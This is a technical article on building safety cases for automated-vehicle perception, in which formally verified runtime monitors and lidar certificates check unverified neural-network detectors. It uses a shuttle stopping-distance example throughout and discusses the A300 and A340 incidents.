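# Safety cases for AI perception with a formally verified monitor and an unverified detector

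## How a verified monitor and an unverified detector work together

An automated vehicle, aircraft or train perceives its surroundings through a detector, which turns camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into a list of objects or a position estimate. The detector is a learned component, usually a neural network, and nobody can currently prove that it reports every obstacle. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a much smaller program that checks a safety condition while the system runs and can trigger a fallback, a simple action such as braking to a stop. Because the monitor is small, they can formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. A safety case for the pair is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

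Monitors of this kind are older than machine learning in vehicles. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants all use them. The component being monitored is now a machine-learned detector. The proof covers the monitor, but much of the danger comes from objects the detector leaves out of its list.

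### The parts, and a shuttle as an example

In a typical vehicle, the sensors feed the detector, and the detector passes its list of objects to a planner, which chooses a path and a speed. The monitor sits between the planner and the brakes. As long as the safety condition holds, the monitor lets the planner's command through, and otherwise it hands control to the fallback.

Take an automated shuttle that drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h). From alarm to working brakes it needs 0.5 s, and it then slows by 4 m/s every second. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

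D = v × t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m.

The monitor calls for braking when the reported gap to the nearest object in the path falls to 17.5 m plus a margin. The margin must cover the distance the shuttle travels between checks, which is 1 m for a monitor that runs ten times a second, and any measuring error that makes the reported gap larger than the real one. If that error never exceeds e, a margin of at least 1 m + e ensures that the real gap is still above 17.5 m when the monitor calls for braking.

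A competent team can write this rule in a few lines of code and prove that the code follows it, but they can't do the same for the detector.

### Why the detector resists proof

A proof needs a specification. One inequality is enough to specify the braking rule, but a detector's specification would have to state which images contain a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to help specify perception systems, argues that this is difficult because every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense and no one can describe which. For a colour camera with one million pixels, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits.

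A pedestrian is hard to define precisely in words. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Each attempt to fix the definition replaces one undefined term with another. A logical formula has the same problem. One could define a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) objects that "leg" is no easier to specify over pixels than "pedestrian". Human labellers also have trouble applying definitions. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) examines a rule that separates pedestrians from cyclists by whether at least one foot is on the ground, and in some pictures nobody can tell. The white paper concludes that the training data must count as part of the specification, but the data only gives examples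 and does not define the right answer for images outside the data set.

The other obstacle to verifying the detector is its size. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known general method can take impractically long as the problem grows. Where verification succeeded, it covered only small sets of inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) still judges that the methods do not scale to the large networks in modern driving software, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) names both scale and missing specifications as the severe problems. The missing specification seems the more fundamental problem, because even a faster verification tool would have nothing to verify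 the detector against.

Collision avoidance does not require recognizing obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal and colleagues) shows that reaching a destination without a crash depends only on the total area that obstacles occupy. A shuttle that must not hit anything solid therefore does not need to know whether the object ahead is a cyclist. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from industrial robots, where the objective "do not collide with a human" becomes a comparison between the braking distance and the distance to whatever the laser scanner senses. That requirement is easy to state because it refers to measured distances. Objectives that depend on machine-learned perception are much harder to translate into requirements, and a requirement written over raw sensor data can be too conservative or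 impossible to run.

### The Simplex architecture

When engineers cannot prove a component correct, they usually add a safeguard around it. Lui Sha described one such design, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises. Simplex has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the system ran.

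*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a team can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The fast program rearranges the list through a small verified object, which prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so the team doesn't need to understand how the fast program works.

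A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Simplex instead checks a weaker condition, that the simple controller could still rescue the system after the command. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe this check using two regions of states. The designer defines a safe region, which excludes collisions, and inside it a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Control switches to the simple controller at the boundary of the recovery region. For the shuttle in front of a stationary obstacle, the safe region is every state with a gap above zero, and the recovery region is every state in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance for the current speed. This distance is about 5.6 m at 5 m/s and 17.5 m at 10 m/s.

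Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. A fallback can also be a single fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll and pull to keep aircraft from flying into the ground.

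Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults the designers have assumed. In the shuttle, if the detector software crashes, it must not overwrite the monitor's memory or take its processor time.

The monitor also has to know what state the system is in, a condition the classic examples meet almost unnoticed. Jackson and colleagues' main criticism of Simplex is that it gives the controller a simple counterpart but leaves the conversion of sensor data into controller inputs in the trusted base, the part of the system on which safety depends. That was reasonable when control was the hard part, but in an automated car, perception is more complicated and more error-prone than control. The sorting example doesn't apply here because there is no easy way to check that a list of objects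 is complete. The detector can return the same empty list when the road is clear and when it has missed a child.

### Three things a monitor can read

Which of the detector's errors a monitor can catch depends on where its information comes from.

In the simplest design, the monitor reads the detector's output. Traditional monitors work this way, and Ferreira and colleagues observe that they often assume the perceived state is correct. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, relies on the car's full perception system to locate other road users. If the shuttle's monitor works this way, it receives a reported gap r, which may differ from the real gap g. The team has proved that the monitor brakes whenever r is at most 17.5 m plus the margin. To conclude that the shuttle never hits a stationary obstacle, they also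 need r ≤ g + e at every check, which no proof about the monitor can establish.

Suppose the detector misses a person standing in the lane, and the nearest object on its list is a parked van 60 m beyond them. Then r exceeds g by 60 m. When the person is 17.5 m away, the monitor compares 77.5 m with its threshold and lets the shuttle drive on, exactly as its specification requires. The shuttle hits the person at 10 m/s, even though the monitor's code is correct and the proof remains valid. A late detection is nearly as bad. If the detector first lists the person at 10 m, the shuttle travels 5 m before the brakes take effect and hits the person at about 7.7 m/s.

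A monitor can instead read its own sensor data. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues pair the learned detector with a classical geometric algorithm that finds obstacles in lidar data and whose limits they can analyse. The maximum safe speed depends on the vehicle's braking ability and the distance at which the algorithm is sure to find an obstacle of a given height. On the shuttle, the van at 60 m would no longer matter, because the monitor would itself measure the distance to the person and brake in time, provided the person falls within the analysed limits.

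Jackson and colleagues considered this design and rejected it. They argue that a useful monitor should be verifiable, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of typical conditions, and that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot do all three at once. They give the example of snow, which reflects lidar pulses. An algorithm that tells snowflakes from obstacles may be too complex to verify, and without one the designer must choose a crude threshold. If the monitor brakes when 10% of the points lie close, it can overlook a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view, but a threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle risks braking for snow on an empty road. Later work supports part of this objection. Bansal and colleagues, writing in 2026 about their own earlier design, concede that it can degrade performance substantially even when the learned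 detector makes no mistake, and that its only response is a full stop. The drawbacks are false alarms (interventions when there was no danger) and reduced speed, which may be acceptable for a slow shuttle but may not be for a car on a motorway.

Jackson and colleagues instead propose a runtime certificate, which is a set of selected sensor readings that the main system gives the monitor as evidence that an action is safe. The term is unrelated to certification by an authority. The complex main system finds the readings and the monitor only has to check them, much as in the sorting example. To justify driving on, the shuttle's main system would have to present lidar readings that cover the path ahead densely enough and show that it is clear. If a person is standing there, the lidar measures a shorter distance, so no set of genuine readings can meet this requirement. The sensors sign their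 readings, so the main system cannot invent them.

Real designs can mix these sources. The 2026 design by Bansal and colleagues keeps the lidar monitor but lets it take the lane's position from a learned component, under formally stated conditions.

### The safety case and its five claims

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, such as "the monitor orders braking whenever the reported gap reaches the threshold". The evidence for this claim might be a computer-checked proof. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for instance why a proof about the source code also holds for the program on the shuttle's processor. A claim made without justification is an assumption. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to check directly against evidence,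 so the makers of the case break it down until they reach claims that evidence can support or refute.

Why go to this trouble when one could simply drive the shuttle and count collisions? Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, answer that testing on its own is not enough where people need very high confidence; they also require a thorough understanding of how the critical components work inside. For a monitored detector, the argument needs five claims:

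1. The monitor meets its specification.
2. The specification implies safety, if the inputs are true and the fallback works.
3. The monitor's inputs are true enough.
4. The fallback works.
5. What is left is rare enough to accept.

Formal verification mainly covers the monitor's code, and each of the other claims can be false even if that proof is correct. If the specification omits the reaction time and sets the threshold at 12.5 m, a monitor that follows it perfectly will still let the shuttle hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. The rule might also wrongly assume that obstacles stand still. The shuttle takes 3 s to stop, and in that time a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers 15 m, so the gap would have to be 32.5 m instead of 17.5 m. The step from the rule to "no collision" can also be proved mathematically, but its premises about how people and vehicles move come from observation.

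The detector can affect whether the monitor's inputs are true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that every such system acts on a model of its world, which must be accurate, and that this accuracy cannot be assured when machine learning builds the model. All three designs depend on the claim that the monitor's inputs are true, but they differ in what the claim is about. If the monitor reads the detector's list, the claim is about a neural network. If it reads lidar data, whether its own or in a certificate, the claim is about the physics and geometry of a sensor, which engineers can at least write down. Jackson and colleagues state that sensors and actuators remain in the trusted base of their design.

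The fallback depends critically on the deceleration of 4 m/s². On a wet surface that allows only 2 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 17.5 m to 30 m, and a shuttle that starts reacting 17.5 m from an obstacle reaches it at about 7 m/s. The designers can lower the speed, increase the threshold distance or restrict the operating conditions (the places, speeds, weather and traffic for which the system is approved). They must also show that stopping is safe under those conditions, which is easier on a campus road than on a level crossing.

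Some risk remains, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The estimate of that risk depends on how often obstacles lie in the path, how often the detector misses one, and how often the monitor fails at the same time. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming that. For example, fog that hides a person from the camera can also weaken the lidar signal.

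## What a proof about the monitor establishes

A monitor is easiest to verify when it takes the detector's output as given, because its input is then only a few numbers, which on the shuttle are the reported gap, the speed and the time. A full proof covers every step from a model of how the shuttle moves to the machine code that orders braking. It supports the safety case's first claim, that the monitor meets its specification, and the mathematical part of the second claim, that the specification implies safety.

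*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method of the same name for deriving such monitors. The method uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover (a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs) for systems in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carries the method through to machine code for a small robot in a corridor. Its model assumes the robot can stop instantly, which is close enough because the robot drives slowly relative to its braking power. A shuttle at 10 m/s needs 17.5 m to stop, so its proof must also account for the braking distance, but the steps are the same.

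### A proof for the shuttle, step by step

The proof starts with a model of the shuttle's motion. While the shuttle drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, the gap g shrinks at the rate v (g′ = −v). The monitor runs at least once every p = 0.1 s and either lets the shuttle continue at 10 m/s or orders braking. After the order, the shuttle keeps its speed for the reaction time t = 0.5 s and then slows at a = 4 m/s² (v′ = −a) until it stops. For now, the model gives the monitor the true value of g.

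The safety condition is g ≥ 0. The theorem to prove has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] g ≥ 0.

The proof establishes that if the starting condition holds, then g ≥ 0 after every possible run of control followed by motion, however often the two repeat.

Nobody can check infinitely many rounds one at a time, so the proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. The safety condition alone is not enough, because a gap of 1 m at 10 m/s satisfies it and still ends in a collision. A suitable invariant is that the gap is at least the distance the shuttle still needs to stop. Before any alarm, this distance is 17.5 m. When s seconds of the reaction time have passed, it is v × (t − s) + v² / (2a), and once the brakes engage, it is v² / (2a).

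Three smaller proofs then give the theorem. The invariant must hold at the start, which is true if the shuttle sets off with a gap of at least 17.5 m. It must imply g ≥ 0, which it does because a stopping distance is never negative. The remaining proof, that every round preserves the invariant, takes more work. Suppose the monitor lets the shuttle drive on only if g ≥ 18.5 m. Before the next check the gap shrinks by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 m, which leaves at least 17.5 m. Otherwise the monitor orders braking. During the reaction time, the gap and the distance still needed both shrink at the rate v. Once the brakes work, the distance still needed changes at the rate

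d/dt [v² / (2a)] = v × v′ / a = v × (−a) / a = −v,

which is again the rate at which the gap shrinks. The difference between the two stays constant throughout the stop, so if the shuttle had enough room when the monitor ordered braking, it has enough room at the end. Bohrer and colleagues report that for models like theirs KeYmaera X usually finishes the proof automatically once someone supplies the invariants.

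The next step is to derive the runtime check. Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank that must not overflow to show why neither the safety condition nor the invariant itself is safe to use as the check. A monitor that checks for overflow raises the alarm after the tank has already overflowed, and one that waits for the invariant to fail raises it when the fallback is no longer proven to work. A shuttle monitor that waited for the gap to fall below 17.5 m might first detect this at 16.5 m, because the checks are 0.1 s apart. The shuttle would then hit the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s.

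ModelPlex checks instead whether the model could have produced the step that the vehicle has just taken or is about to take. In logical notation this is ⟨control; motion⟩(x = x⁺), which means that at least one run of the model leads from the old values x to the new values x⁺. The formula contains differential equations and open choices, so it is too slow to evaluate while driving. The theorem prover therefore converts it in advance into plain arithmetic that implies it, and the vehicle only has to insert numbers. The arithmetic may be stricter than the original formula, which can cause needless alarms, but it never accepts a step that the model rules out. For the shuttle's commands, it comes to this:

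(g ≥ v × (t + p) + v² / (2a) and the command is to drive on) or the command is to brake.

At 10 m/s the right-hand side of the inequality is 10 × 0.6 + 12.5 = 18.5 m. Deriving the check automatically also avoids mistakes. For example, Mitsch and Platzer note that people easily forget to test a physical limit at both the beginning and end of an interval.

This check on commands is the controller monitor, one of three monitors that ModelPlex derives. The model monitor compares the motion since the last check with the motion the model predicts, and the prediction monitor tests whether a command would stay safe if the real motion differed from the model by a bounded amount. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that ModelPlex differs from Simplex in checking the whole model, whereas Simplex monitors check only the control decisions. It illustrates the need for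 this with the example that renaming a proof about a bouncing ball from "bouncing-ball" to "car" does not make a car safer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) combines an offline proof with a runtime check in the same way for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of formal driving rules. The proof shows that every state the model can reach is safe, and the runtime check shows that the measured state is one of them.

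An exact comparison between measured motion and the model would raise constant false alarms, because real sensors always deviate a little. Bohrer and colleagues therefore accept any motion that stays within the region their proof needs. Suppose a cyclist approaches the shuttle at 5 m/s. The gap closes by 1.5 m per check instead of 1 m, which an exact comparison would reveal at once. The looser check would pass until the gap fell to 17.5 m, the distance required for a stationary obstacle, but the shuttle needs 32.5 m for the cyclist.

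Checking the motion also reveals some of the detector's errors. If the last reported gap was 70 m and the detector then lists a person at 10 m, the gap has shrunk by 60 m in a tenth of a second, which is impossible under the model. The alarm comes too late to prevent the collision. If the detector never lists the person, there is no alarm, because the reported gap to the van behind them shrinks by exactly 1 m per check, as the model predicts. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states the central theorem of ModelPlex in terms of sensor measurements and control choices. The system is safe if the formula is true for them, but this does not establish safety when the measurement is wrong by 60 m.

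### From the formula to machine code

The proof so far concerns real numbers and an abstract program, while the shuttle has a processor with 32-bit integers. VeriPhy automatically extends the proof to the processor. It stores two bounds for each quantity, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value always lies between them. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the bounds on the threshold are 18.4 m and 18.6 m and the gap is 18.5 m, the result is unknown, and the program uses the fallback.

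The program around this check is a loop. It gets a command from the unverified controller, tests it, replaces it with the fallback if the test fails, and sends the result to the actuators. Then it reads the sensors and tests the motion. VeriPhy writes the loop in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program does.

No single theorem prover covers all of this, so KeYmaera X handles the motion, Isabelle/HOL the arithmetic and HOL4 the program. To avoid relying on KeYmaera X alone, Bohrer and colleagues export its proofs, which run to about 200,000 steps, and recheck them with a separate verified program. This takes 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot. They also list what one must still trust: about 12,000 lines of code at the core of the other two provers, definitions translated by hand between them, a parser, the solver for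 real arithmetic, and the memory protection that isolates the monitor from the unverified controller. The list is short by the standards of vehicle software, and errors in most of these items would be unlikely to produce an unnoticed false proof.

The larger premise is that the sensor readings equal the true values. The specification of the function that reads the sensors requires this, and engineers fill in that function by hand. On the robot, it calls the driver of a distance sensor. On the shuttle, it would fetch the gap reported by the detector, so the theorem would hold only if a neural network reported the exact distance to the nearest obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues note that intervals could in principle represent sensor error. This would weaken the premise from "exact" to "wrong by at most e" (a perception contract), but someone would still have to justify e.

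VeriPhy also gives no guarantee once the motion check fails. The loop ends, and unverified code runs a best-effort recovery. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes follow-up work that makes execution more robust and covers more kinds of models, including models of robots that follow waypoints.

### Monitors generated from a specification

ModelPlex starts from a model that includes the physics. In NASA's Copilot and in RTLola, an engineer instead states a condition on streams of incoming values, such as "the reported gap is at least 18.5 m or the brakes are on", and the tool generates the monitor from it. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) applies formal verification to monitors of this type written in Rust. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use "formal monitor" for both verified monitors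 and those that a tool has generated from a formal requirement.

Generated monitors are quicker to build and can check almost any condition, including ones for which nobody has a model of motion, but their guarantee is narrower. If the tool is correct, the monitor evaluates the condition as written, even if the condition's threshold is too low. The engineer still has to show separately that the condition keeps people safe, a step that ModelPlex includes.

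Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tried this approach on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A tool turned the rule into C++ code, which they compared with an offline evaluation but did not prove correct. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one of the failures it caught, low sun made a pedestrian vanish from the detector's output for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because the detector had detected that pedestrian earlier.

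The two missed failures matter more here than the 29 successes. In both, the detector classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule, that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator can evaluate this rule because it has the real pedestrians' positions, but a vehicle on the road can't.

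### The premises that remain open

Whichever tool the team uses, the result depends on conditions that no proof about the monitor can establish. For the shuttle, these are the main ones:

| Premise | In the shuttle's proof | How it can fail | Can a check while driving reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input accuracy | The reported gap exceeds the real gap by at most e | The detector misses a person | Not from the detector's output alone |
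| Timing | The monitor runs every 0.1 s and the brakes respond within 0.5 s | Other software overloads the processor | Yes, with an independent clock |
| Physical model | The obstacle stands still and the road is level | A cyclist approaches | Partly, if the gap shrinks too fast |
| Actuators | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² | The road is wet | Usually only once braking has begun |
| Hardware | The processor executes the code correctly | A memory fault changes the threshold | Only with separate hardware checks |
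| Choice of property | Keeping the stopping distance prevents harm | A person steps in from the side | No |

Researchers often leave such premises unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. They distinguish guarantees about a model from guarantees about a real system in its environment, and define assumptions as the conditions that allow a guarantee about the model to carry over to the real system. They sorted the assumptions into 14 types, and one assumption can belong to several. Modelling assumptions account for 53.8% of the labels they assigned, and sensing and perception assumptions together for only 8.5%, although safety is the most common guarantee, at 27%.

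The 8.5% covers only what authors write down, which may differ from what their results depend on. Li and colleagues note that perception assumptions are sometimes implicit in a larger abstract model, and they left out research on real-time scheduling, which partly explains why timing assumptions are rare too. Even so, perception assumptions made up a smaller share under safety guarantees than under performance guarantees, the opposite of what one would expect. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They cite one proof that explicitly assumes at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A monitor can count missing measurements, but missed obstacles are harder to count because the detector still delivers a complete-looking list on time.

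### Two aircraft incidents and the choice of property

The last premise in the table, the choice of property, has caused problems in aircraft without machine learning. Littlewood and Rushby analyse two examples.

On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor on the aircraft checked for faults in a data bus, the shared line that carries data between the electronic systems. It could not detect such faults directly, so it checked for implausible data, and its designers had classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor registered a bus fault and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the main instrument displays.

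Littlewood and Rushby stress that this monitor did what its requirement prescribed, and a formal proof of its code would have succeeded. The problem was that a high roll rate is a poor sign of a bus fault, and a false alarm had severe consequences. They doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor within that subsystem and suggest changing the design instead, for example by using a fault-tolerant bus or data checksums. A shuttle team could make the same mistake if its software rejected a sudden jump in the reported gap from 70 m to 10 m as bad data. The software would then discard the detector's late but correct report of a person.

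The other case is an Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two engines lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier sent the commands. Both computers had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not put its data on the bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

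A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning. The computer that displays warnings ignored it because its designers had programmed it to accept this warning only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can estimate the levels more accurately. The accident investigators recommended letting the device trigger the warning at any time. The software had again followed its requirements, but those requirements defined a healthy computer incorrectly.

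Littlewood and Rushby therefore advise taking monitored properties from the system's safety case instead of from the requirements of its components. Critical software usually meets its component requirements, so a monitor that checks them again will seldom find anything. The faults are often in the requirements themselves, or they appear only when several components interact. For the A340, they propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. A wrong distribution shows up early in the flight, long before an engine stops, and monitoring for it seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

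On the shuttle, a component requirement might be that the detector delivers a list every 0.1 s and reports each pedestrian on it with high confidence. A detector that misses a person can meet both conditions. The safety case supplies a better property, that the path is clear for at least the stopping distance. But choosing this property doesn't make the monitor's input more accurate. Littlewood and Rushby's advice depends on reliable sensors, and their risk formula has a separate term for failures in anything the monitor shares with the main system.

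### Monitoring the assumptions themselves

If a guarantee depends on assumptions, one can try to monitor them while the vehicle runs. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose giving each assumption of a proof its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. Another monitor combines these estimates into an overall confidence that the proof still applies. A violated assumption doesn't always lead to an accident, so they regard this figure as a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe.

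Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses neural networks to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. The proof assumes that the vehicle started in a state the analysis covers, that it moves as modelled, that its errors in locating the pipeline and measuring the distance to obstacles are bounded, and that the obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports ones that aren't there. The assumption about missed obstacles matters only while the detector reports no obstacle, and the assumptions about false obstacles and distance error matter only while it reports one. Leaving out the assumptions that are irrelevant at the moment gives a higher and more useful confidence figure.

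Combining the estimates is difficult because the assumptions are related. Murky water can make the detector miss one obstacle, report another that isn't there and misjudge distances, all at the same time. Suppose four assumptions each hold with a probability of 90%. The probability that all four hold is 66% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 90% if their relationship is unknown. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to learn the dependencies from training data and simulations, but these may not resemble the conditions in which the vehicle later has problems.

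The proposal is a position paper without test results, and it leaves several problems unsolved. The lower bound is valid only if the designers have identified every assumption that could fail. The confidence figure describes the present, but a shuttle takes 3 s to stop, so its assumptions must also hold for that long. The proposal also leaves open what the vehicle should do when confidence drops.

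Missed obstacles pose a more basic difficulty because the monitor cannot observe the true distance to an obstacle. It has to infer from other signals whether the detector is right. Ruchkin and colleagues intend to use the neural network's own confidence scores, after calibrating them so that results with a score of 90% are correct about 90% of the time. This calibration holds on average, over conditions like those in the calibration data, so the network can still report an empty road with high confidence when a person is standing on it. The assumption monitor will then report high confidence in a proof whose main premise is false.

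## Proofs for monitors that check the sensor data themselves

Two designs remove the detector from the trusted base by having the monitor work from lidar readings. In certified control, the main system selects the readings for a runtime certificate, while in Perception Simplex the monitor runs its own obstacle detection algorithm. The proofs for both designs cover only obstacles too large to fit between the lidar beams.

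### Why certified control gives the monitor no perception of its own

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions). A monitor that only makes an avoidable crash less severe does not count as sensitive.

Verifiability, sensitivity and tolerance are easy to achieve two at a time. A monitor that never lets the vehicle move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, but that system is too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, is not sensitive enough because it may brake too late.

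Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own perception can have all three, because telling obstacles from snow takes complex software, but they do not prove that it is impossible.

In certified control, the main system identifies which lidar points come from snowflakes, removes them and submits the rest to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor only checks that the remaining points, whose laser pulses passed between the flakes, cover the path densely enough. If the main system misclassifies a branch as snow and removes its points, the certificate has a gap where the branch is, and the monitor rejects it.

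### What the lidar certificate proves

Suppose the shuttle's lane is 3 m wide and the monitor has to protect the space up to 2 m above the road. The certificate then covers a rectangle of 3 m by 2 m at a distance of 18.5 m, the gap at which the monitor must order braking. It contains horizontal rows of lidar points and a nominal height for each row. Because the points lie at different distances, the monitor first projects each one along its ray onto the plane of the rectangle. For example, a point 37 m ahead and 2 m to the right becomes a point 1 m to the right. The monitor then makes three checks, shown here with spacings chosen for illustration:

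- Distance: every point is at least 18.5 m away.
- Spread: every row reaches from the left edge of the lane to the right edge, and the rows reach from top to bottom.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row are at most 0.2 m apart, neighbouring rows are at most 0.4 m apart, and no point lies more than 0.05 m above or below its row's nominal height.

Six rows of 16 points, or 96 points in all, can meet these conditions.

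The proof that the checks are sufficient starts with a lemma about points on a line. If points run from one end of the line to the other with no gap wider than 0.2 m, any stretch longer than 0.2 m must contain at least one point, because a stretch without points would have to fit inside a gap. Jackson and colleagues use this lemma to show that an obstacle nearer than 18.5 m, wider than the gaps between points and taller than the gaps between rows, must block at least one ray in the certificate. The lidar would then measure the distance to the obstacle along that ray, and the distance check would fail. Therefore, no set of genuine readings can pass all three checks while such an obstacle stands in the space that the rays cross.

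The exact height limit seems to need a small correction. Jackson and colleagues state it as the row spacing plus one deviation, here 0.45 m. But the points in one row may lie 0.05 m too high and those in the row below 0.05 m too low, which leaves a gap of 0.5 m. An obstacle 0.47 m tall could fit into that gap, so the limit should include the deviation twice. This is easy to fix, but the error is in the weakest part of the proof, the step from one dimension to two, which Jackson and colleagues argued in a sentence and did not check with a tool.

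The rays also spread out from a single sensor, so they cover the full 3 m only at the distance of the rectangle. Six metres ahead of the shuttle, they cover a strip about 1 m wide. This does not affect stationary obstacles, because an earlier certificate covered their positions when the shuttle was still 18.5 m away. But a person who steps into the lane from the side at 6 m may stand outside the rays, in which case the certificate remains valid despite the person being there.

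### Code, tests and extensions

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the specified checks, using a loop invariant for each loop. They gave a short general proof of the lemma about points on a line. They also used Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, to search for counterexamples with every number of points from 3 to 99, and found none.

The monitor has 32 lines of code. The controller has 2,162, almost 70 times as many, even though it uses no machine learning. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, and only the other 98 generate the certificate. Counting all 2,162 is still fair in one respect, because no error in any of them can make the monitor accept a blocked path if the readings are genuine.

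The proof covers only the monitor's source code, whereas VeriPhy's proof extends to the machine code. Because the monitor is written in Python, its safety also depends on the Python interpreter. Jackson and colleagues would use a stricter language in a real vehicle. Their test car ran an earlier version of the monitor, which sorted the points itself. They moved the sorting into the controller before doing the proof, and they regard the two versions as equivalent.

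The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. They used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered the cables out as snow. The monitor rejected the certificate because the points were no longer dense enough. These tests show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure error rates.

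The lidar version also lacked the signatures that stop the main system from altering a reading. Jackson and colleagues found that a simple method with a shared secret signs and verifies 100 points in 1.4 ms, while the widely used RSA method takes 506 ms, far too long for a monitor that runs every 0.1 s. Their camera version does include signatures and time stamps, and its monitor rejects images more than 0.8 s old. The shuttle travels 8 m in that time, so its braking threshold would have to grow by 8 m.

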